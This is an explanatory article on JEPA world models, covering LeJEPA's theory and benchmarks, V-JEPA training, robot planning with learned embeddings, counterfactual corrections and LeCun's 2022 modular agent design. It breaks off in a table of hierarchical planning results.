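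LeJEPA's total loss is a weighted sum of the prediction error and the average of $T(u)$, and Balestriero and LeCun recommend a weight of 5% for the second term. The version for pictures needs no slow copy, stopped gradients or predictor. It takes two large and six small views of each picture and pulls all eight embeddings towards the average of the large views' embeddings. Balestriero and LeCun consider a predictor justified only when one side has information the other lacks, such as a robot's action.

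### What LeJEPA proves

The main theorem is about which distribution of embeddings works best when nobody knows what they will be for. Its simplest part concerns linear regression on frozen embeddings. If the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the embeddings spread by $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ along their main directions, the total variance of the fitted coefficients is

$$\sigma^2 \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\lambda_k}.$$

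For a fixed total spread, this quantity is smallest when all the $\lambda_k$ are equal. With two directions and a total of 2, spreads of 1 and 1 give $2\sigma^2$, but spreads of 1.9 and 0.1 give about $10.5\sigma^2$. The cloud should therefore be equally wide in every direction, which is true of many shapes besides a Gaussian.

The Gaussian comes from the analysis of methods that predict a label by averaging over nearby examples. For averages within a small radius $r_0$, the part of the squared bias that depends on the density $p$ of the embeddings is

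$$\frac{r_0^4}{(K+2)^2}\, \tau_g^2\, J(p), \qquad J(p) = \int \|\nabla \log p(z)\|^2\, p(z)\, dz,$$

where $\tau_g^2$ measures how steeply the label changes. $J(p)$ is large if the density has sharp edges or narrow ridges. Among all distributions with a given total spread, the isotropic Gaussian has the lowest $J$, and no other distribution equals it.

The result requires a smooth density and label function, a finite $J$, and new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. It also requires that the label be equally likely to depend on every direction in the embedding. The proof leaves out a term that links the label's slope to its curvature. If the two are related, that term is of the same order in $r_0$ as the one the Gaussian minimises. For kernel regression, a close relative of this method, the Gaussian minimises an upper bound on the worst-case bias rather than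 the bias itself.

The assumption about directions seems the least realistic for a robot. Someone building a robot to handle cups knows that a cup's position and weight will matter more than the pattern on its glaze, and an embedding tuned to those properties could perform better than the Gaussian. The theorem describes a sensible default for a general-purpose encoder.

The theorem also doesn't show that the embeddings contain anything useful. A program that assigned every picture a random point from a Gaussian distribution would satisfy SIGReg perfectly. Only the prediction error forces related pictures to have related embeddings, and the theorem doesn't cover what the encoder learns from prediction. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) examines that question.

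The guarantee against collapse is firmer, but it is also incomplete. By a classical theorem, two distributions are identical if all their one-dimensional projections match, so an embedding that passed the test in every direction could not be collapsed. In practice, the program tests only a limited number of directions, $M$. Balestriero and LeCun's bound on the remaining error shrinks as $M^{-2\alpha/(K-1)}$, where $\alpha$ measures the distribution's smoothness and $K$ is the embedding's dimension. With $K = 1{,}024$ and $\alpha = 10$, testing a thousand times as many directions would lower the bound by only about 13%, so the bound is useful only for extremely smooth distributions.

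The method works because the program draws new directions at every step. Drawing 16 new directions per step worked better than using a fixed set of thousands. When the researchers hid the X in two dimensions of a 512-dimensional cloud, the program could find it and spread it out with 16 directions per step.

LeJEPA also trained stably on more than 60 network designs, and its loss did track the quality of the embeddings, as measured by accuracy on labelled pictures, with a rank correlation of about 85%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, LeJEPA reached 79% accuracy, essentially the same as the 79.3% of a JEPA from 2023.

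LeJEPA's average scores across eight other image datasets are mixed, although Balestriero and LeCun say it consistently outperforms the older JEPA on such tests. With every label available, the smaller of their two LeJEPA models averaged 79.5% and the larger 77.6%, compared with 78.5% for the older JEPA and 80.7% for an improved version of it. LeJEPA needed a third as many passes through the training data. It looks like a simpler way to get similar embeddings with less training, which is valuable for anyone who wants to train a JEPA without weeks of tuning.

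Researchers still use some of the older tricks. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a driving model that LeCun co-authored, combines SIGReg with stopped gradients. Judging by its title, *LeVJEPA* (2026) extends the approach to video "without the heuristics".

### What the networks practise on

The choice of what to hide determines what the network has to learn. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA, the older image model in the comparison above. I-JEPA divides a photograph into a grid of small patches and picks four target blocks, each covering 15 to 20% of the picture. The context is one large block covering at least 85% of the picture, minus any patches that overlap the targets. The context encoder embeds only the remaining patches. For each target block, the predictor takes these embeddings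 and the positions of the block's patches, and predicts an embedding for each patch in the block.

Large blocks matter because a network could fill in a single missing patch by continuing the texture around it, but it needs some idea of what the picture shows to fill in a fifth of it. The slow target encoder processes the whole photograph before the program cuts out the target blocks, so the embedding of a patch on the cup's handle can reflect that it belongs to a cup. The I-JEPA team found this order crucial for embeddings that capture meaning.

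Training the large model took less than 72 hours on 16 graphics processors. That is less than a tenth of the computing time used by MAE, a comparable method that reconstructs the missing pixels.

V-JEPA applied the same idea to video in 2024. According to *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025), V-JEPA takes clips of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels and cuts each clip into 1,568 pieces, each 16 pixels square and two frames deep. It then hides most of the pieces, because neighbouring frames are usually so similar that a network predicting only a few scattered pieces could copy the answer from the frame before.

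V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, kept this objective but expanded the training set from 2 million videos to 22 million videos and images, with more than a million hours of footage, and the model from 300 million parameters to a billion. Assran and colleagues trained it on short, low-resolution clips, then switched to clips of up to 64 frames at higher resolution for the last 12,000 of about 250,000 steps. Training at full resolution throughout would have taken one processor roughly 60 years, and this schedule cut that time by a factor of 8.4. In a later stage, they added a predictor that takes robot actions, which turned the encoder into a world model for planning.

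V-JEPA 2.1, its 2026 successor, changes the objective. Its predecessors measured error only on the hidden pieces, so nothing directly required the embedding of a visible piece to describe what was at that spot. *Human-JEPA* (2026) describes the remedy, a second loss on the visible pieces:

$$L = L_{\text{hidden}} + \lambda L_{\text{visible}}.$$

This should help with tasks that depend on exactly where things are, such as finding the rim of a cup. *Human-JEPA*, which adapts the method to video of people, takes the targets for the visible pieces from a frozen copy of the starting network, because targets from the slow encoder drift during training.

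### Recognition and anticipation

To score an encoder, researchers usually freeze it and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its embeddings. I-JEPA scored 79.3% on ImageNet with the simplest kind, a linear probe, compared with 77.2% for MAE and 81.0% for iBOT, the strongest rival in the comparison. iBOT learns by matching the embeddings of altered copies of a picture, and people have to choose the alterations. When I-JEPA trained at a higher resolution, it scored 81.1%, about the same as iBOT.

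I-JEPA was much worse than iBOT at telling plant and animal species apart, scoring 47.6% on the iNaturalist collection compared with iBOT's 57.3%. A loss of fine detail doesn't seem to explain the gap, because MAE, which has to reconstruct every pixel, scored only 32.9%. Keeping detail in an embedding evidently doesn't make that detail easy for a simple probe to use.

The video models are strongest at recognizing motion. For understanding how people handle objects, the most encouraging result in the JEPA literature is on Something-Something v2, a dataset of short clips with labels such as "pushing something from left to right". V-JEPA 2 identified the action in 75.3% of clips, and in 77.3% at higher resolution. The best competing video encoder, InternVideo2, reached 69.7%, and DINOv2, a leading image encoder that processes each frame separately, reached 50.7%. VideoMAEv2, which learns by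 reconstructing pixels, had a published score of 56.1%, though possibly with a different probe.

V-JEPA 2 trails some caption-trained models on tasks that need only a single frame. On ImageNet it scored 85.1%, compared with 88.0% for SigLIP2, which learns from pictures and their captions. Another caption-trained model, Perception Encoder, has reached 89.8% with its own settings. Across six tests at the same resolution, V-JEPA 2 averaged 87.5% and InternVideo2 averaged 87.0%.

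V-JEPA 2's lead in motion may come partly from its training data, which included the Something-Something clips without their labels. Assran and colleagues also selected YouTube scenes that resembled the training sets of several of the benchmarks. They caution that the encoders were trained on different data, so the scores can't isolate the effect of the JEPA objective.

Scaling up improved scores modestly. Eleven times as much data raised the average across six tests by 1.0 point, the larger network raised it by 1.5, and longer training raised it by 0.8. With 600 million parameters each, V-JEPA 2 scored 74.0% on Something-Something, slightly below the original V-JEPA's 74.3%. The scores may have had little room to rise, since several were already above 85%.

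Anticipation is closer to what a world model is for. In the Epic-Kitchens-100 benchmark, the system watches someone cook and must name the action that will start one second later, out of 3,568 combinations of verb and object. Recall-at-5 measures how often the right answer is among five guesses, averaged over the kinds of action. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7%. The previous record, 27.6%, belonged to PlausiVL, which uses a language model and has about eight times as many parameters. V-JEPA 2's score rose steadily with size, from 32.7% at 300 million parameters to 38.0% at a billion, and higher resolution raised it to 39.7%. It still misses most of the time, and its accuracy falls when it predicts further ahead. The selection of YouTube scenes for its training also drew on this benchmark's training videos.

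An encoder that scores well on motion may not be the best basis for planning. Zhu and colleagues built their driving model on frozen embeddings from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, because DINOv3 had worked better than V-JEPA 2 in earlier experiments with JEPA world models. They suggest that its detailed local embeddings may be the reason. V-JEPA 2.1's extra loss addresses V-JEPA 2's weakness in local detail.

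JEPAs have become harder to distinguish from rivals such as DINOv3. Like JEPAs, the DINO models, SigLIP2 and Perception Encoder learn by comparing embeddings, without reconstructing pixels. The V-JEPA models differ because they predict hidden parts of a video and need no captions.

The table gives scores in percent. The I-JEPA and LeJEPA scores come from the papers that introduced those systems and use linear probes. Assran and colleagues measured the V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 scores with a more powerful probe, so ImageNet scores are comparable only within each pair. The last column gives the best scores of non-JEPA systems from about the same time. It lists two for ImageNet in 2025 because Perception Encoder reached its higher score with its own settings. Both systems were also tested with stronger probes than LeJEPA and trained on different data.

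| Date | Model | Training data | Parameters | ImageNet | Something-Something v2 | Epic-Kitchens-100, recall-at-5 | Best non-JEPA scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | I-JEPA | 1.3 million pictures | 632 million | 79.3 (81.1 at higher resolution) | – | – | ImageNet: iBOT 81.0 |
| 2024 | V-JEPA | 2 million videos | 600 million | 80.0 | 74.3 | – | ImageNet: DINOv2 86.1; Something-Something: InternVideo2 69.7 |
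| June 2025 | V-JEPA 2 | 22 million videos and pictures | 1 billion | 85.1 | 77.3 | 39.7 | ImageNet: Perception Encoder 89.8 (own settings), SigLIP2 88.0 (same probe as V-JEPA 2); Something-Something: InternVideo2 69.7; Epic-Kitchens: PlausiVL 27.6 |
| November 2025 | LeJEPA | 1.3 million pictures | about 630 million | 79 | – | – | ImageNet: Perception Encoder 89.8 (own settings), SigLIP2 88.0 |

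## How a learned world model chooses actions

A trained encoder and predictor can forecast where a push will leave a cup, but they don't choose the push. In LeCun's design, a planner chooses it by model-predictive control, using a learned model in place of an engineer's equations. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the cost module that this planning also needs, which scores each future the world model predicts.

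### One round of planning

Suppose a robot has to move a cup to a marked spot, and its operator supplies a photograph of the cup already standing there. The planner passes the current camera picture $x_0$ and the goal photograph $g$ through the same encoder, which gives $\hat z_0 = E(x_0)$ and $z_g = E(g)$. It then draws many random sequences of $H$ actions, where $H$ is the planning horizon. For each sequence the predictor runs $H$ times, and after the first step it takes its own last output as input:

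$$\hat z_{t+1} = P(\hat z_t, a_t).$$

The cost of a sequence is the distance between the last predicted embedding and the goal's embedding:

$$C = \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2.$$

For a toy example, let embeddings have only two numbers, the first for how far right the cup is and the second for how far it tilts. The cup is at (0.2, 0.1) and the goal is (0.8, 0.1). Each unit of force moves the cup 0.1 to the right, unless the push is so hard that the cup tips over. The planner draws three sequences of two pushes:

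| Candidate | First push | Second push | Predicted embedding | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.04 |
| B | 3 | 4 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.01 |
| C | 6 | 5 | (1.3, 0.6) | 0.50 |

A falls short, B overshoots slightly, and C knocks the cup over. The planner could pick B, but most systems first refine the candidates with the cross-entropy method. This method keeps the best few sequences, computes the average and spread of their actions, and draws a new batch from a bell curve with that average and spread. If the planner keeps A and B, the new average is a push of 2 followed by one of 3.5, which would bring the cup to 0.75 at a cost of 0.0025. After several rounds, the samples cluster around one good plan.

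The robot then makes only the first push, of strength 2, and takes a new picture. The model predicted that the cup would be at 0.4. If the table is wet and the cup has slid to 0.5, the robot plans again from 0.5, looking for pushes that add up to 3 instead of 4.

This procedure requires no task-specific training. The robot can be given a new task with just a new goal photograph. This is the main advantage of planning over using a policy, a network that maps what the robot sees directly to a command. *DINO-WM* (2024), an early planner of this kind that LeCun co-authored, demonstrates this with pairs of runs that start from the same picture and reach different goals.

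### Real robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested the procedure on real robots in 2025. They froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters on just under 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people remotely operate a tabletop arm. Each frame came with seven numbers for the position, orientation and opening of the gripper, and the change in these numbers from one frame to the next served as the action. The recordings included failed attempts, and the researchers used no labels for tasks or success. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

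The training loss had two parts. The first was the error of single-step predictions from real frames. The second was the error after two steps, with the predictor's first output fed back in as input, so that the network was also trained on its own slightly wrong embeddings.

The researchers then ran the model on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, with one ordinary camera and no further training. They compared it with two other systems. Octo is a policy that had learned from more than a million robot recordings, and the researchers trained it further on Droid. Cosmos is a generative world model from Nvidia that had learned from 20 million hours of video. The researchers adapted it to Droid and used it for planning in the same way. The table gives success rates in percent, with ten trials per task in each laboratory.

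| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 | 60 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 | 60 | – |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 | 70 | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 | 80 | 0 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

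V-JEPA 2-AC was also much faster than Cosmos. On one graphics processor, Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose a single action, using 80 samples per round over ten rounds. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800 samples per round, so it evaluated each candidate about 150 times faster. Moving an object took up to 18 actions, so planning could take about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and over an hour with Cosmos. This is the best evidence so far for LeCun's claim that a planner shouldn't waste effort predicting pixels, although it compares only two models, which differ in many ways besides what they predict.

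With 20 trials, the success rates are imprecise, and an observed 65% is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 82%. The robot grasped the box in only 25% of the grasping trials but picked it up and placed it in 65% of the longer ones. Placing the box requires grasping it, so either the two tests differed in difficulty or chance played a large part.

The robot also had human help. In effect, a person made the plan and the world model filled in the movements. In the comparison with Cosmos, both planners looked only one action ahead, so they couldn't work out that they must first move away from the target spot to fetch the object. The researchers therefore supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The planner worked towards the first photograph for 4 actions, the second for 10 and the final goal for 4.

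The model was also sensitive to camera placement. It had to infer from the picture which way "left" and "forward" were for the arm, and the arm's base was often out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked for all their experiments.

Even one step ahead, the predictions were only roughly right. In one reaching test, the action the model scored best moved the arm in the right direction but about half as far as the correct action would have. Replanning makes this error tolerable because the next action can cover most of the remaining distance. The arm ended within 4 cm of its target in all three reaching tests.

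### Smaller models that plan in a second

Sixteen seconds per action is still far too slow for a robot that has to catch a falling cup. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues cut planning time to under one second in *LeWorldModel* (2026), though only in simulation. Their model, LeWM, has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor. It learns its encoder and predictor together from recorded pictures and actions, using a prediction loss and SIGReg, the penalty against collapse.

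LeWM plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM because it describes each frame with a single embedding, a list of 192 numbers. DINO-WM uses frozen embeddings from DINOv2, with one for every patch of the frame, or about 200 times as many as LeWM.

Maes and colleagues compared LeWM with DINO-WM and PLDM, an older end-to-end JEPA, on four simulated tasks. LeWM did best on Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, and on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to reach a given pose. Its success rate on Push-T was 18% higher than PLDM's, and it beat DINO-WM there even when DINO-WM also received readings of the agent's own position. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a simulated arm in three dimensions, but LeWM did better on that task when both planners had the same amount of computation.

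LeWM came last in the easiest test, walking from one room to another. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg may be the cause, since it spreads the embeddings over 192 dimensions when the scene varies in only a few. If so, the round Gaussian distribution that LeJEPA's theory recommends as a general default is a poor fit for very simple worlds.

A small network could read the position of the Push-T block from LeWM's embeddings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999, and its angle with a correlation of 0.990. The model's prediction error rose sharply when objects jumped to random places in the middle of a video. A sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This is roughly what a planner needs, since an object's colour doesn't usually affect how it moves.

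Later systems have improved on these results. Planning with *LeWAM* (2026), which also learns its encoder from scratch, succeeded in 98.7% of Push-T trials, 100% of cube trials, 93.3% of trials in a more complex scene and 74% of puzzle trials. It averaged 91.5%, against 82.7% for the better of two versions that used frozen DINOv2 embeddings. *PACE-WM* (2026) adds a memory of the actions already taken, which raised success at Reacher from 82.7% to 92.7%, and a better planning criterion raised it further to 98%.

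Random search may be the weakest part of these planners. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) replaces it with a network that learns to propose the next action directly. The resulting planner was 1.9 to 16.5 times faster than LeWM and had a higher average success rate on all four tasks. Average success fell to 69.3% when the researchers kept the same embeddings but went back to searching with the cross-entropy method. However, the system becomes more like an ordinary policy as the network takes over more of the search.

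Basile Terver, LeCun and colleagues studied in 2026 what makes physical planning with JEPA world models succeed. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), they found that the key is combining action conditioning with prediction in embedding space rather than pixel space. Action conditioning is necessary because a planner can't use a model to compare actions if the model ignores them. On embeddings, the survey cites a separate study that tested what the embeddings of video world models contain, and found that learning to predict, rather than to reconstruct, makes them informative about actions.

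### When the distance misleads

All of these planners assume that a smaller distance between embeddings means less work left to do, but the prediction loss does not guarantee this. For example, an agent's goal might be directly on the other side of a wall that has a door at one end. If nearby positions have similar embeddings, a planner with a short horizon will move the agent straight up to the wall and get stuck in a local minimum, where every step towards the door increases the embedding distance to the goal.

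Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, tried to build the number of remaining steps into the embedding itself. If $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next one and $g$ the goal, they train the encoder so that

$$\|E(s) - E(g)\| \approx 1 + \gamma\,\|E(s') - E(g)\|,$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. In words, each state should be one step further from the goal than the state that follows it. The training data contain bad routes as well as good ones, so the loss penalises overestimates of the distance much more than underestimates, which makes the result follow the best recorded routes. The best version also lets the distance from $s$ to $g$ differ from the distance back, which makes sense for cups, since knocking one off a table is easier than returning it.

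They tested this in the room with the wall and in small random mazes. Compared with the better of two standard JEPAs, the method raised the success rate in the room from 55% to 71% when the agent's training data contained small steps, and from 89% to 96% when they contained larger ones. In the mazes it raised the rate from 54% to 63%, which left more than a third unsolved. Destrade and colleagues think the distances are still inaccurate for faraway goals, because training covers few pairs of distant states and the signal from them is weak.

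LeCun's JEPA design relies on prediction to produce good embeddings, but in these small worlds the best encoder for planning learned only from the distance rule. The researchers trained the predictor afterwards, on top of that encoder. When they trained both networks together, so that the encoder also had to support prediction, success fell to 61%, 85% and 43%. Destrade and colleagues expect prediction to be more useful where outcomes are partly random, which they were not in these rooms and mazes.

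*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) compares the three main remedies for collapse: a slow target network, penalties on variance and covariance, and a push towards a Gaussian distribution. In a task with a cup, all three produced embeddings that mixed tipped cups with upright ones. A planner that measures distance between such embeddings can treat a cup on its side as nearly the same as the goal, which would matter for a robot in a kitchen. For goals forty steps away, planning failed in 38 to 52% of trials with the cup and in 41 to 76% of trials in a second task, Cliff. Most of the failures were irreversible.

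The encoder may also leave out physical information that the planner needs. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls this "physical representation laziness" and finds that it persists even though SIGReg prevents collapse. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the agent's actions changed only a small part of the picture and plain LeWM succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. Adding a loss that requires a network to recover the action from the embeddings before and after it raised success to about 35%, because the encoder then had to represent what the action changed. A frozen DINOv2 encoder with the same addition reached only 16%.

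For a robot arm in a cluttered kitchen, a cup may take up only a small part of the image. These results suggest that preventing collapse is the easier part of the problem, and that a planner also needs some signal about which differences between scenes matter for its task. The remedies above get that signal from recorded actions and routes, so they rely less on learning by watching.

Using photographs as goals raises a related problem, because a photograph of the finished job has to exist before the robot starts. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory, but at home a person would have to load the dishwasher first to photograph the goal. A photograph also specifies details that don't matter. If it shows the robot's arm on the left, a plan that puts the cup in the correct place but leaves the arm on the right gets a worse score. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting their world model to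 a language model so that people can state goals in words.

### Does the compounding-error objection apply to LeCun's own design?

In a rollout, the predictor runs on its own output. This makes it autoregressive, like a language model generating text, so errors can build up in the same way. Maes and colleagues say that prediction errors accumulate as the horizon grows and can spoil the plan, and Assran and colleagues list the same problem among the limitations of V-JEPA 2-AC.

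How bad this gets depends on the physics. Suppose each prediction adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by $L$ at each step. After $H$ steps the error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ equal to 1 mm and $L = 1.2$, this gives 26 mm after 10 steps and 187 mm after 20. With $L = 0.8$, the error never exceeds 5 mm, however long the rollout. A cup teetering on the table's edge behaves like the $L = 1.2$ case, while a cup that friction brings to rest in a shallow dip behaves like the $L = 0.8$ case, because small differences in the push fade.

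LeCun's formula for language models counts an answer as wrong if it contains any error, and a missing "not" can reverse an answer's meaning. A world model's errors are more often a matter of degree. For example, a plan that leaves the cup 5 mm from its mark is usually good enough. A planner can also make fewer predictions by using larger actions. In the simulated block-stacking experiments of Matoses Gimenez and colleagues, one prediction covers a complete skill of 256 control steps, such as moving a block onto another, so a task of six skills needs 6 chained predictions instead of 1,536.

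That planner succeeded in more than 90% of tasks requiring up to six skills when it had hand-written labels for the skills and rules for when each one applied. With skills learned from unlabelled demonstrations, it did as well on single-skill tasks, but its success rate on tasks of two to five skills was only half to three quarters that of the labelled version. Beyond six skills, even the labelled version got worse. The researchers found that the search, not the world model, limited performance on these longer tasks.

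Long plans would also be hard to search for even with a perfect model. If a robot can choose among five pushes at each step, there are 25 sequences of two pushes and almost four trillion sequences of eighteen. A few thousand random samples would easily cover the two-push sequences but only a tiny fraction of the eighteen-push ones. This is why researchers are interested in hierarchical planning, which sets distant subgoals first and works out the movements later.

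The main reply to the objection is that the planner discards its predicted embedding after every action, or every few, and starts again from a new image, so prediction errors last only as long as one plan. The planner did this in the toy example when the cup slid too far. V-JEPA 2-AC's first action covered half the distance it should have, and the arm still reached its target.

Replanning is a good reply to this objection, but it has limits. It can't undo irreversible actions, such as breaking a cup. It also doesn't help if the first action is wrong because the model misjudged what would happen ten steps later, as when a robot sets a cup down in the only place where it will later need to put a pan. The more the first action depends on accurate long-range predictions, the less replanning can help.

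The same argument applies to language models, because a coding agent that tests its program also gets a fresh observation. The agent can also check a step before acting on it, whereas nothing checks a rollout in embedding space until the robot moves. So compounding error is a problem for both designs when feedback comes late or mistakes are permanent, and a modest one when feedback is quick. It is no general reason to prefer world models. The case for them has to rest on better predictions of physical events, which experiments like those above can test.

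### What a different action would have done

Replanning uses the new picture but ignores the gap between what the model predicted and what happened. If the cup slid farther than predicted, that gap provides information about the wet table. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku (2026), in *Counterfactual World Models*, use the gap to work out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently under the same hidden conditions, which ordinary planners can't do. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) stresses that those conditions must stay the same. A counterfactual changes only the decision, so a model that also changes the wind or the patch of water hasn't produced one.

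One example is a boat pushed by a current that nobody can see. Before the boat moves, a world model can at best predict its average final position over all likely currents. After it moves, the boat's position shows how far this particular current pushed it. To judge whether the captain chose badly or was unlucky, the boat's owner needs to know where another heading would have led in that same current.

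Recorded experience alone can't determine what a different action would have produced under the same conditions. Suppose a hidden disturbance $U$ is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome of action $a$ is $U$. The outcome of another action, $a'$, is also $U$ in one possible world and $1 - U$ in a second. In both worlds, each action produces outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the records look the same. But if someone took action $a$ and got 0.9, $a'$ would have given 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. No record contains both actions under the same disturbance, so no amount of data or computing power can distinguish the two worlds. In June 2026, the survey *World Models* made the general point that several models can fit all observed data perfectly and still disagree about counterfactuals.

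An assumption about physics fills the gap. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, their effects nearly add up over a short time. Let $\mu(a)$ be the model's average prediction for action $a$, and let $r = y - \mu(a)$ be the gap between the observed outcome $y$ and that prediction. The estimate for the alternative action adds the same gap to the model's prediction for it:

$$\hat y(a') = \mu(a') + r.$$

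Suppose the boat headed east and the model predicted that it would end 10 m east of its start, but it ended 10 m east and 3 m north. For a westward heading, the model predicts 10 m west. The method corrects this to 10 m west and 3 m north, because the current would have pushed the boat north on either heading. This takes two calls to an ordinary world model and one correction, with no retraining.

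It is only approximate, because a boat that heads west enters different water, where the current may differ. Over a step of length $h$, the action and the disturbance each move the boat by an amount proportional to $h$, but the effect of one on the other takes time to build up and grows only as $h^2$. The squared error, relative to the uncertainty the disturbance creates, shrinks as $h^2$, so halving a short step cuts this relative error to about a quarter. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku also prove that no method with the same information can guarantee a faster rate.

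They tested the correction in rendered simulators where hidden disturbances, such as an offset in a motor, caused about half of the variation in outcomes. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions explained. In four simulators (a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching arm and a container of liquid), the correction raised $R^2$ from 38–46% to 86–96% with the same trained world models. A predictor with perfect knowledge of the simulator but no access to the observed outcome scored about 50%. When the researchers shuffled the observed outcomes between events, scores fell to 6% or lower, which confirms that the gain comes from the information in each outcome about its own disturbance.

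The highest scores depend on a small network that translates embeddings into physical quantities such as joint angles, and this network requires labelled examples. Without it, the corrected scores were still 73–94%. In a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, the same two families of encoder had corrected scores of only 71–74%, which rose to 90–94% with sixteen times as much data.

The correction also helped a planner choose actions. The planner received an event that had just happened and a goal that a different action would have reached, and had to find that action. It succeeded in 35–69% of events with the correction and in 9–25% without it. A planner with the true simulator but no information about the outcome succeeded in 14–23%.

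The correction helps a robot choose its next move mainly when a disturbance lasts, as with a permanently misaligned wrist, rather than when it keeps changing, as with gusty wind. When a fault persisted over three steps, the correction raised the success rate from 4–25% to 11–51%. It made little difference when each step brought a new disturbance. With no disturbance, it lowered the success rate by 4 to 15 points, because the planner was then correcting for noise in its own model.

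The assumption of separate forces fails in two common situations. The first is when a worn motor delivers only part of each command. The error is larger for larger commands, so the error from one action doesn't carry over to another. With a fault like this, the corrected model scored 6–11% at best, compared with 41–42% for the uncorrected one. The second is when objects make contact. In Push-T, whether the pusher touches the block can depend on the disturbance. Even with perfect average predictions, the correction explained less than 6% of the variance in the block's velocity, while predictions that ignored the outcome explained 20–39%.

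Those failures limit how much the method can help with the cup on the table, because a push starts with contact and a wet surface changes how far each push moves the cup. The work is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, as Infobae points out, and all of its experiments ran in simulation, with one correction per step. So far, the method helps world models learn from unexpected outcomes in water and air, but helps much less when objects touch.

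## How much of LeCun's 2022 design has been built

The planners that move cups and T-shaped blocks implement only part of a larger design. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) described an agent with six modules. LeCun wrote that almost all of the ideas had appeared before in some form, and that he was proposing a way to fit them together. Every module would pass gradients to the others, so the agent could use them to adjust a plan and lower its predicted cost.

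### The six modules

The perception module, which estimates the current state of the world from camera images, is the most mature part of LeCun's design, thanks to large video encoders such as V-JEPA 2's. But LeCun also wants perception to extract only what the task requires. An agent travelling to an office by train, for example, would pick out platform numbers at the station and faces at the office. V-JEPA 2's encoder computes the same embedding regardless of the task, so it does not meet this requirement.

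In LeCun's design, the world model fills in what perception misses and predicts what will happen next. V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWM are small working versions, but each predicts only one future. LeCun's world model should represent several possible futures, because events are uncertain. For example, a train to Paris may run or be cancelled.

The actor proposes sequences of actions and improves them. Its slow mode is model-predictive control, which already works on real robot arms. In its fast mode, a policy reacts without planning. LeCun's agent has a single world model that can handle only one complex task at a time, so he wants the agent to train the policy to imitate its finished plans. It could then do familiar tasks, such as walking to the station, without planning. The network in *Beyond Action Prediction* that proposes actions directly is close to this fast mode, but it has been shown to work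 only on small tasks.

The cost module gives each state a number for how bad it is, and the actor looks for plans that keep this number low:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i \, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j \, TC_j(s).$$

The terms $IC_i$ are fixed drives that engineers write, such as a penalty for a low battery or for being close to a fire. The terms $TC_j$ form the critic, a network that learns to predict future values of the fixed drives. In the simplest version, it minimises $\|IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau)\|^2$, where $\delta$ is a delay. After a few days when the battery ran low, the critic would predict a high penalty for leaving home with a nearly empty battery, without simulating the whole trip.

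V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWM have no such drives and only minimize the distance to a goal photograph. Destrade and colleagues train distances to reflect the number of steps remaining, which serves part of the critic's function in small mazes.

The last two parts are a short-term memory, which stores past and predicted states with their costs, and a configurator, which sets up all the other modules for the task.

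### A journey at three time scales

If the trip takes five hours and the agent makes two movements a second, a complete plan has 36,000 movements. No planner could search through plans that long, and prediction errors would ruin them anyway. LeCun proposes stacking JEPAs so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below.

With three levels, the top one might plan in one-hour steps, the middle one in one-minute steps and the bottom one in half-second steps. The top level needs five steps to get from the flat to the office. Its first prediction, such as "at the station with a bag", becomes the goal for the middle level, which plans up to 60 steps. The first of those predictions, such as "at the front door", becomes the goal for the bottom level, which plans up to 120 movements. A candidate plan at all three levels takes at most 185 predictions instead of 36,000, and the agent replans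 as it goes.

The levels should also represent different things. The bottom level has to track the agent's hand and the door handle. The top level can't predict either an hour ahead, so its embedding should drop them, just as a JEPA should drop the leaves outside the window.

### Hierarchical planners in 2026

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduced HWM, which adds one upper level to existing planners. An encoder compresses a series of movements into a "macro-action", which for the robot arm is a list of just four numbers. The upper level plans with these macro-actions, and both levels use the same embeddings. The table gives success rates in percent.

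| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm, pick up and place a cup | 0 | 70 |
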